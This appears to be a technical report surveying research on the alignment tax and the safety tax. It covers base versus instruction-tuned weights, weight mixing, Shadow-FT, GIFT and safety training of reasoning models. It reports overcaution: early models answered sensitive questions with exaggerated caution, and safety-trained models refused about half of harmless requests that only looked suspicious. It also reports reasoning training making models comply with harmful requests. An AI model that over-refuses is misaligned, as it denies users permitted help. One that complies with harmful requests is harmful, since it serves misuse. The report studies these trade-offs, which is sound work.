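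For summarising, Anthropic trained preference models to judge summaries, using an existing set of human comparisons. Large preference models trained on a mixture of those comparisons and Anthropic's own did as well on each kind as models trained on that kind alone. This shows that one model can learn to recognise both a good summary and a harmless reply. But Anthropic did not train a model to write summaries, so the experiment did not test whether a model writes good summaries after alignment, which is what the firm summarising hospital notes needs.

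### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, also trained its models for harmlessness. Early on, this made some of them answer every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blamed how they had collected the data. A model can score well on harmful requests by saying it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than being useful. And because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, the model learned what to avoid but not what a good response to a harmful request would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

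The conflict was strong in the preference models. One trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the same was true the other way round. Larger models coped better with both at once. Bai and colleagues combined the two aims in a single training loss,

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

and raised λ, the weight on harmlessness, from 1 to 10. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. They suggested that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. A small model that can't tell them apart has to treat both with suspicion or both with trust.

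These percentages describe the models that do the judging, not the assistants that customers would use. When crowdworkers judged the assistants only on helpfulness, they preferred those trained for helpfulness alone to those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some safety tax therefore remained, even where scores on the general tests had gone up.

### Developers who need small models

If commercial models followed the 2022 pattern, fine-tuning would reduce performance for developers who needed small models but not for those who used large ones. Developers could switch to a larger model, but the computing needed for each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so moving from 2.7 billion to 13 billion would take nearly five times as much. A firm whose product runs on a phone might not be able to switch at all.

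Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw wrong conclusions about large ones. A provider that checks for an alignment tax only on its largest model could make the opposite mistake and not notice the tax on small models given the same training.

Later comparisons only partly support the pattern. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, compared the base and chat versions of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took sentences from research papers in economics and three other fields, cut each off before a technical term, and recorded how highly the model ranked the missing term among possible next tokens. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay".

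The base versions generally did better, as the 2022 results would predict for models of this size. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B lost the most in all four fields. But Qwen2 1.5B, the smallest model, lost little and sometimes improved, as did Llama 3.1 8B. How the companies trained their chat models probably mattered more than size here. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledged that finishing someone else's sentence is an unnatural task for a chat model. Part of the drop may therefore not appear when a customer asks the model a question.

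Instruction tuning often helps small models on tasks that require following instructions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on working out what a user wants from a message, a common job in customer service. Instruction tuning raised the study's combined score by 0.012 to 0.095 in all six comparable pairs of base and tuned models below 9 billion parameters. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.632, while the 7-billion-parameter base version scored 0.600. A developer with that task could save money by choosing the smaller, tuned model.

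Small models also seem to need the tuning more. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared tuned models with base models that had example conversations in their prompts, much as Askell and colleagues had done. The tuned versions averaged 4.45 and the prompted base versions 4.06 among models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the averages were 3.74 and 2.83, so the advantage of tuning was more than twice as large. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) also found the largest gains in small models when it tested mathematics, the reverse of Anthropic's trend.

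*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, and its results resemble Anthropic's. Instruction tuning had mixed and sometimes harmful effects in models of up to 2 billion parameters, but made larger models more robust. A developer can't infer from size alone whether tuning will help, because that also depends on the task and the provider's method.

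There is still little evidence for the general claim that the tax shrinks as models grow. Canale's (2026) review of how risks change with scale, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cited only the two Anthropic papers for this claim. Canale also argued that researchers should measure how much capability a model loses in reaching a fixed level of safety. Bai and colleagues did not bring their models to the same level of safety, so a small model could have lost more on the tests than a large one and still ended up less safe.

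Canale's own pilot study instead measured how much computing it took to train risky inclinations out of a model's answers. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing needed grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger would need about nine times as much, so this training would take a smaller share of a computing budget that grew with the model. But the growth was faster among the larger models, and the result for sycophancy was inconclusive.

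### Can the tax be negative?

Bai and colleagues called the improvements in their large models "alignment bonuses" and saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on their results. It argues that the best outcome is a negative tax, where a method makes a system more capable by aligning it, so that even a company with no interest in safety has to use the method to compete. Its main example is RLHF, which all the leading AI companies adopted, probably for commercial reasons. The post says companies would still face small trade-offs between safety and performance, but from a better starting point.

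A commenter replied that this credits alignment with gains that came from training for helpfulness. The commenter thought capabilities would probably have improved if the people rating answers had rewarded only helpfulness. The post's defenders answered that refusals matter little compared with the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. Both sides can be right, because they use different baselines. RLHF improved Anthropic's large models relative to their base models, but the crowdworkers' choices showed that harmlessness training had a drawback compared with training for helpfulness alone.

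Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. Developers who look only at the average can also miss losses on particular tasks, such as InstructGPT's in translation.

Fiction may be another such case. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave 28 models the openings of professionally written short stories and compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. By one measure, the author's sentence was typically two to four times as unpredictable for the model as its own, and the gap was significantly wider for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Sui also found that less predictable writing tended to get higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extreme. The same training that helps a company selling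 a customer-service assistant could therefore hurt a company selling a tool for novelists.

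## Choosing between base and instruction-tuned weights

A company that sells a tool for novelists may be able to avoid some of this loss by building on a base model. Providers of open-weight models often publish the base model alongside the instruction-tuned version. Published comparisons have conflicting results on which of the two works better.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal et al.) compares eight pairs of models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The largest gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was for Meta's Llama 3 70B. With no solved examples in the prompt, the base version solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruction-tuned version 58.2%. With eight solved examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%, and the tuned model scored higher than the base model in four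 of the other seven pairs.

A comparison on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations such as doses and risk scores, also checked whether the benefits of tuning carry over to a specialist field. With no solved examples in the prompt, the base model outscored its instruction-tuned counterpart in six of the eight pairs. Adding one example did not close this gap. For Llama 3 70B, it increased the base model's lead from 6.8 points to 19.1.

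Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, got the opposite result when they tested what models know about populations, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and income. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 94 tasks based on US surveys. The tuned version did as well or better overall in all five pairs. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks and lowered it on a few, mainly for the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

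### How prompting and scoring decide the result

How the researchers collected and marked the answers probably matters more than the difference in subjects between these tests. Munjal and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For base models, they started each attempt with a different token, which made the 20 attempts differ. For instruction-tuned models, they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.05, so low that most of the 20 attempts were probably almost identical.

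A model is much more likely to solve a problem in 20 varied attempts than in one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the model repeats the same answer 20 times, the chance stays at 10%. Munjal and colleagues studied how much a base model could improve with better sampling, and left testing the same sampling on tuned models to future work. As with best-of-n sampling, a developer would also have to pay for all 20 attempts and for picking the right one.

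Tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, while a small helper model extracted the answer from the base models' output. Something in this set-up seems to have hurt the tuned models badly. With no solved examples in the prompt, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 84.8% on GSM8K, while the tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%.

In Munjal and colleagues' test, the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 97.7% and the tuned version scored 67.9%, a gap of nearly 30 points. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.0% for the same tuned model on GSM8K, without solved examples or credit for the best of 20 attempts. Using that score, the gap would be under five points.

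Some of the MedCalc scores look like lucky guesses. The base Qwen3 0.6B got 93% of the diagnosis questions right, while the base DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, got 68%. Many clinical scoring systems give a small whole number, and 20 different guesses will often include it. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models, have the same scores in six of seven categories, which suggests an error in one set of scores. These two models have the largest gaps between base and instruction-tuned versions in the MedCalc results.

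The measured gap between base and tuned weights can even depend on the automatic grader. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the base Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points according to one grader and by 0.8 according to another. One of the graders rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different typesetting command.

Plečko and colleagues avoided most of these problems because they didn't need a written answer. They offered lettered options and read off the probability the model gave to each letter as its next token, so wordy models weren't penalized. If "yes" had a probability of 0.01 and "no" had 0.03, they divided 0.01 by the total of 0.04 and recorded 25% for "yes".

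But neither version did well enough to be useful. The best open-weight model averaged 33 on these tasks with the more favourable style of question, on a scale where 100 means that a model's answers match the survey data. A firm that needs to know how common diabetes is in some group would be better off looking up the figure than asking either version.

Sharma and colleagues found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was a good guide to how much base models knew about a field but was unreliable for chat models. Developers therefore need to compare base and chat models themselves, using their own prompts, the software that will read the answers, and only as many attempts as they would pay for in use.

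### Mixing the two sets of weights

A developer who has both versions can also make a model that lies between them. If θ_base stands for the base model's parameters and θ_tuned for the instruction-tuned model's, the mixed model is:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λ(θ_tuned − θ_base)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Suppose a parameter is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the tuned model. With λ = 0.25, its value in the mixed model is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.42. Doing this for every parameter produces a complete model without any training. The mixed model is the same size as the other two, so running it takes no more compute.

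Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied weight interpolation, also called model averaging, to the alignment tax in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They took the technique from research on keeping models accurate with unfamiliar data. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open-weight model, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

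In one study, researchers averaged the weights of a model from just before preference training with its weights from just after. Both versions were already instruction-tuned, so averaging could undo damage from the preference training but not from the earlier instruction tuning. The researchers also tested several other remedies, including stopping the training early and penalising large changes to the weights. Nearly all of these gave a worse trade-off than averaging between reward and keeping the model's old abilities.

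Mixing pretraining text into the training, as OpenAI had done with PPO-ptx, did worse than weight averaging on two of three kinds of test, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Most developers could not use this method because providers often keep their pretraining data private.

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging by the features that each model relies on. In their simplified theory, each model uses *n* features, of which *n*ₒ are common to both, and each feature fails with probability *p*. Averaging improves accuracy more when the models' tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is:

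F( √2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + nₒ) ) − F( (1 − p) · √n )

F is a cumulative distribution function, so it rises with the number in its brackets. If the models share no features, the number in the first brackets is √2 times that in the second, and similar tasks benefit most from averaging. If they share all their features, the two numbers are equal and the advantage disappears. Intuitively, varied features are less likely to fail all at once.

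The derivation is for a single-layer classifier, so it doesn't prove anything about a full language model, but it suggests that averaging should help most in the early layers. Those layers handle basics such as word meanings, which are useful both for translation and for giving answers people like. Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the earliest block improved both the reward and the test scores.

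Heterogeneous model averaging divides the model into blocks of layers and gives each block its own mixing ratio. The developer fixes the average of the ratios and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because searching over more ratios fits the reward too closely.

Lin and colleagues also tried this version on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. They set the average ratio to 0.2, which by their formula keeps a fifth of the change made by preference training. The model's reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not fully remove the tax.

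*Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies partial adaptation, which mixes a tuned model with its original base model. The researchers, at the financial data company Bloomberg, tried nine values of the mixing weight λ, from 0 to 1, on 18 pairs of models. They tested the mixed models on 21 sets of tasks with solved examples in the prompt. These included tasks common in financial work, such as classifying a document or copying out a company's name, where software has trouble parsing a chatty answer.

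The best value of λ was below 1 for all 18 pairs, and for 17 of them the best mix beat both original models. The table shows five of the pairs. Its last column gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, from the tuned model to the best mix at following open-ended instructions. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mix | λ of best mix | Change in win rate |
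|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

Without any mixing, the base model did better than the tuned model in nine of the 18 pairs and worse in the other nine. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did better than the tuned ones, but the tuned versions did better from Llama 3.1 onwards. Meta's later tuning seems to have done less damage to this kind of work. The type of task matters too. Mistral 7B v0.3's chat version had one of the largest losses in Sharma and colleagues' test of technical terms, but its tuned version beat the base in Bloomberg's tests.

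The largest gain over the better of the two original models was 2.5 points, for Llama 3 8B, but its win rate fell by nearly 16 points. With larger models, developers could often improve task scores with very little loss in win rate. If they accepted a 1% relative drop in win rate, they could raise the tuned Llama 3 70B's score on the 21 sets of tasks by 4.9%, using a λ of 0.625.

İrsoy and colleagues picked the best λ using the same tests they reported, so the gain on a new task may be smaller. They also did not test whether the mixed models still refused harmful requests, and a model closer to its base might refuse fewer.

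A developer can also use mixing to repair damage from its own training. *Soro* (2026) describes a chatbot for Tajik speakers, made by giving Google's Gemma 3 extra training in Tajik and then mixing the result with Google's own instruction-tuned version. A mix of about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma worked best for both model sizes and helped recover general abilities.

### Fine-tuning one version and using the other

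A little extra training on a developer's own examples can make an instruction-tuned model worse, even at the task in those examples. Wu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 coding examples using LoRA, a lightweight method that learns a small correction to the weights. The model's average coding score fell from 50.9 to 41.5.

Their alternative, Shadow-FT, trains the base model and adds the resulting change to the tuned model:

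new θ_tuned = θ_tuned + (trained θ_base − θ_base)

If training moves the base model's parameter from 0.40 to 0.43, the tuned model's parameter goes from 0.48 to 0.51. In the coding experiment, the resulting model scored 51.7, slightly higher than before any training.

The transfer is plausible because the two versions are so similar. Wu and colleagues summed the absolute differences between the two versions' weights and divided by the total magnitude of both sets, so identical models would score 0. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.016. They also trained both versions of Qwen3 8B. At the start, the tuned version's loss was 22.6% higher than the base version's, and its gradients, which determine how far each step moves the weights, were 3.25 times as large. They took this as a sign that earlier tuning was interfering with new learning.

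Shadow-FT's average score was 0.2 to 3.7 points higher than direct fine-tuning's for all seven models in the paper's main experiment, which used 2,000 general examples.

A year later, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *GIFT* that this kind of plain merging could also do harm. They trained models on 2,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores on five mathematics tests. GIFT is also the name of their own method.

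| Instruction-tuned model | Before training | Direct fine-tuning | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Plain merging lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average by 3.3 points but slightly raised the averages of the other three models, which started out much weaker at mathematics. It also lowered the scores of five other Qwen2.5 models, by 8.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4 at 32 billion. Wu and colleagues had reported gains for Qwen3 8B, but it lost 2 points in Ruan and colleagues' test. The two groups used different training data and different tests, so a developer can't assume that a gain in one setting will occur in another.

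GIFT also trains the base model and transfers the change, but it uses the tuned model to decide which parts of the training examples matter. For each token *y*ₜ in an example answer, the tuned model gives a probability *q*ₜ. Training then minimises:

Σ qₜ · ( −log p(yₜ) )

where p(yₜ) is the probability from the model in training. A token with a *q* of 0.9 counts nine times as much as an equally surprising token with a *q* of 0.1.

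GIFT is based on the idea that many of the tokens to which the tuned model assigns low probability are matters of style, and that learning them adds little skill and makes the resulting weight change fit the tuned model less well. These low-probability tokens accounted for about 80% of the loss in ordinary training and about 30% with GIFT.

GIFT also helped with medical exam questions. After training on 10,000 of them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.8 with GIFT and 65.1 with Shadow-FT, up from 62.6 before training. Direct fine-tuning lowered its score to 57.3. Ruan and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, which is fair but may exaggerate the damage from direct fine-tuning, because a developer would normally adjust the settings after seeing a model's score drop.

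Direct fine-tuning works well when the instruction-tuned model is poor at the task, because there is little existing skill to damage. Wu and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision on 10,000 questions about charts. Its score rose from 22.1 to 74.4 with direct fine-tuning and to 74.1 with Shadow-FT.

The starting point also seems to matter less when the developer plans a lot more training. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model for scientific work, built by continuing to train Qwen3. Preliminary tests compared both starting points on a small model, with and without further pretraining, and the instruction-tuned version had an advantage only in coding. The paper suggests that the original provider's tuning may have taught it new coding skills. In other subjects, tuning may only have brought out abilities the base model already had.

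For a firm with a few thousand examples in a field where the tuned model is already competent, the evidence favours training the base model and transferring the change to the tuned model, preferably with GIFT's weighting. Using a base model alone makes more sense for a product that needs short, structured answers and has room for solved examples in the prompt. It may also suit the novelists' tool, where varied text matters more than following instructions.

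### Withheld base models and the cost of testing

This choice isn't always available. Microsoft released Phi-4 only as an instruction-tuned model, and Plečko and colleagues wrote that it withheld the base model because of safety concerns. Those concerns are understandable, since base models haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. But without the base model, developers can't use Shadow-FT, GIFT or Bloomberg's form of mixing. They have to fine-tune the instruction-tuned model directly, which did worst in Ruan and colleagues' comparison, though they could mix the result with the original model, as Soro's developers did. They also can't measure how much instruction tuning reduced performance.

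Lin and colleagues' averaging method requires a copy of the model from partway through tuning. İrsoy and colleagues noted that providers rarely release such copies, especially of the best open-weight models.

When both versions are available, the developer has to run the experiments. A search like Bloomberg's, with nine values of λ and 21 sets of tasks, requires 189 evaluations for each pair of models, and more to check that the mix still follows instructions. Shadow-FT takes no more training than direct fine-tuning, but a careful developer would run both to see which worked better. GIFT adds a short scoring step, which took about two minutes for 2,000 examples on a single consumer graphics card.

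For a small firm, the largest expense may be engineers' time, because these comparisons are of little use without a set of realistic test questions with known answers. Every firm that builds on the same model has to repeat at least some of this work, but the provider could do part of it once for everyone. İrsoy and colleagues suggested that providers mix in some of the base model at the end of their own training. They thought Meta might already have done something similar with Llama 3.3, because Meta had averaged several versions of the model and further mixing helped it much less than it helped Llama 2. This work would then be part of the provider's development tax, like the extra computing OpenAI used to protect InstructGPT's test scores.

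## Adding safety training to a reasoning model

A provider can't make this kind of repair in advance for a developer who later changes what the model can do. Since early 2025, developers have trained open-weight models to reason, which means writing out their working at length before answering. That training often makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. If the developer then adds safety training, the model can lose much of the reasoning ability the developer just added. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Safety Tax*, and the second is usually called the safety tax after that paper.

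### Ten minutes of safety training

Huang and colleagues downloaded three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a DeepSeek model they call DeepSeek32B. They report that all three began as the same instruction-tuned Qwen model and differed only in their reasoning training. They then fine-tuned every parameter of each model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

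The researchers compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, from another research group, has long and varied reasoning generated by a DeepSeek model. For a request for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the reasoning covers why someone might ask, the relevant law and how to decline politely. Training s1.1-32B on eight Nvidia H200 chips took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

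The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the harm score. The harm score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic judge.

| Stage | s1.1-32B: GPQA | s1.1-32B: harm | DeepSeek32B: GPQA | DeepSeek32B: harm | LIMO32B: GPQA | LIMO32B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.40 | 16.7 | 40.40 | 16.7 | 40.40 | 16.7 |
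| After reasoning training | 58.59 | 60.4 | 55.56 | 50.7 | 49.49 | 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 0.8 | 40.40 | 6.3 | 34.85 | 1.2 |
| Then SafeChain | 51.52 | 30.8 | 54.55 | 42.1 | 41.41 | 30.5 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score by 15.16 points (30 questions) for DeepSeek32B, 14.64 points (29 questions) for LIMO32B, and 23.24 points for s1.1-32B. The last model was also tested on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and its average over all three tests fell from 63.40 to 32.49. The original Qwen model averaged 40.76, so the safety training more than erased the gain from reasoning training.

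Training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score on the same average by only 7.09 points, but it also gave less protection. It halved that model's harm score and reduced DeepSeek32B's by about a sixth. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

The difference probably comes from how each dataset teaches the model to use its reasoning. Training on SafeChain preserves long reasoning, which helps with hard science questions but also lets the model reason its way to a harmful answer, whereas training on DirectRefusal teaches it to stop reasoning and decline. For example, one test question asked for the "f word" in Spanish. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still reasoned at length and listed several swear words, though it missed the one it had found before safety training. After DirectRefusal training, it declined immediately.

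The automatic judge marked the first two answers as offensive, but an app for language learners might reasonably answer that question. DirectRefusal's very low harm scores may therefore be partly due to over-refusal.

The initial loss of safety also varies a lot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning alone using Qwen3 models, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the latter increase was not quite statistically significant. These increases are far smaller than the rise from 16.7 to 60.4 for s1.1-32B, whose weights had also changed.

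### Measuring the loss from one stage

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning as:

tax = max( 0, J(θ₀) − J(θ) )

The tax is J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ is its parameters just before safety training, and θ is its parameters afterwards. For s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal, the tax is 63.40 − 32.49, or 30.91 points.

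The definition treats any gain as a tax of zero, so the choice of tasks matters. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 8B on SafeChain, and its average over five tests rose from 84.04 to 84.26, which the formula counts as no tax. But the model got worse on four of the five tests, and a gain of almost ten points on one coding test outweighed the losses in the average. J also does not measure over-refusal, because a model can refuse half of all harmless questions about medicines and still solve every equation.

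### Why the reasoning suffers

DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA when Huang and colleagues trained it on SafeChain, a safety dataset whose text came from a related DeepSeek model. They guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

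As the model was trained on more DirectRefusal examples, its answers to mathematics problems became less like those it had given before, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. A second experiment kept the number of examples at 600 but replaced a growing share of them with versions that s1.1-7B had rewritten in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second experiment is better evidence because only the wording of the examples changed.

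Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, examined a model's weights to explain how safety training damages its reasoning. Earlier research suggested that refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's internal calculations. But when they fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal, the weights in most layers changed along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. They concluded that most of this change was unnecessary and disturbed weights the model needed for reasoning.

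Their remedy was LoRA, which adds a small learned correction to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman set r to 1, the smallest possible value. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training this way on the DirectRefusal data made reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning on the same data did. Their reasoning scores stayed close to where they had started, and the 7-billion-parameter model's improved slightly.

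They also worked out when this should succeed, using a simple linear model. If r is larger than the new task needs by an amount Δ, the loss on the old task is at most about:

C · Δ / d

Here C is the loss from forgetting the old task completely, and d measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. With Δ = 1, the limit is 83% of C when d is 1.2 but under 1% when d is 118.5, two of the simulated values. A skill that uses many directions can therefore survive a slightly imprecise correction.

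Reasoning is plausibly such a skill, but this is still an assumption. It fits another result, that LoRA gave no good trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had no reasoning training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a more severe failure. After two stages of safety training with LoRA, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 67.28 to 16.82. With full fine-tuning, it fell to 43.25.

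### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues used their finding to develop a method called distribution-grounded refinement. The developer asks the model to rewrite each piece of safety reasoning in its own words, then does the same for each refusal. A filter restores the original text when a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The developer then fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way.

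Training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, a tax of 39.3 points. Training it on the rewritten data lowered the score to 48.7, a tax of 9.1 points. The average rate of safe answers was 96.3% with the rewritten data, compared with 99.5% with the original data and 38.3% before any safety training. For s1.1-32B, rewriting the data reduced the tax from 21.4 points to 8.3. But it also reduced that model's rate of safe answers on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, from 91.6% to 82.0%.

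Besides matching the model's style, rewriting removes repetition, which could account for much of the benefit. In DirectRefusal, it replaces one repeated sentence with longer, more varied text. Rewriting recovered 21.2 points on R1-ACT, another dataset with a fixed pattern of reasoning, but only 3.4 on STAR-1, whose reasoning works from written safety policies and varies more.

The reasoning scores have a flaw. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 before safety training, half the score of an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. Xie and colleagues limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens combined, so a model that reasons at length may often have run out of tokens before it answered.

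Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal was enough to teach the model to refuse, raising the average rate of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. After the same training, the model answered only 51.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 100%. Training on all 1,000 examples gave almost the same figure, 49.8%.

Another way to get matching data is to have the model write its own refusals from the start. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a copy of the model to refuse, then keeps only the responses that a separate classifier labels as safe. This relies on the model having already learned something about safety, which a base model may not have done.

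Fu and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate a fixed set of refusals does some damage, even if the model wrote them itself. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, although the first ten tokens mostly determine whether the model refuses or complies. In their method, the model writes a fresh answer during training, and a frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction in its prompt, scores every possible next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so they barely change where the two already agree.

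The new method raised the average reasoning score across five models by 3.04 points over the paper's reproduction of ThinkSafe, and raised a combined score for safety and over-refusal by 4.00 points. Some alignment tax remained in the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, whose score fell from 51.72 before safety training to 47.98 with the new method and 44.32 with ThinkSafe.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

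*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* leaves the data alone and corrects each step of training. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. The paper's method, orthogonal gradient projection, computes one gradient for safety and others for general abilities, then removes from the safety gradient whatever lies along the general ones. With a single general direction *u*, scaled to length 1, the corrected gradient is:

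g̃ = g − (g · u) u

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and the safety gradient *g* be (1, −2). Their dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the corrected gradient is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8), or (1.6, −1.2).

With a step size of 0.1, the uncorrected step changes the parameters by (−0.1, 0.2), which lowers the safety error by about 0.5 but raises the general error by about 0.1. The corrected step is (−0.16, 0.12), which lowers the safety error by about 0.4 and leaves the general error unchanged. Avoiding the rise in general error therefore reduces the progress on safety by a fifth. These estimates use the slope at the starting point, so they hold only for small steps, and the general gradients have to be recomputed as training proceeds.

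The researchers tested this on instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained for long reasoning. They took the general gradients from small sets of helpful and truthful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for following precise instructions from 64.33 to 57.30, and projection brought it back to 63.03. On a test of coping with misleading wording, which neither set of answers covered directly, fine-tuning lowered the score from 77.55 to 69.48, and projection raised it only to 69.72. A developer using this method therefore has to know beforehand which abilities its product needs.

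Projection also lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training took just over four hours with the usual alternative, mixing in general data.

### Rewards for safe reasoning

SAVeR² combines projection with reinforcement learning. The model first learns from 100 written examples to assess whether a request is harmful before it answers. It then writes its own answers to new requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o grades them on four points:

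- whether the reasoning examines the safety of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the answer agrees with the reasoning
- whether a refusal comes with useful advice

The reward is the sum of the four grades, which another language model assigns, using written guidelines for most of them. Sun and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", although that word usually means a program can check the result, as it can for arithmetic or code.

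The same training includes mathematics, coding and general questions, with their own rewards. Whenever the safety gradient g conflicts with the reasoning gradient r, SAVeR² corrects it:

g̃ = g − [ min(0, g · r) / (r · r) ] r

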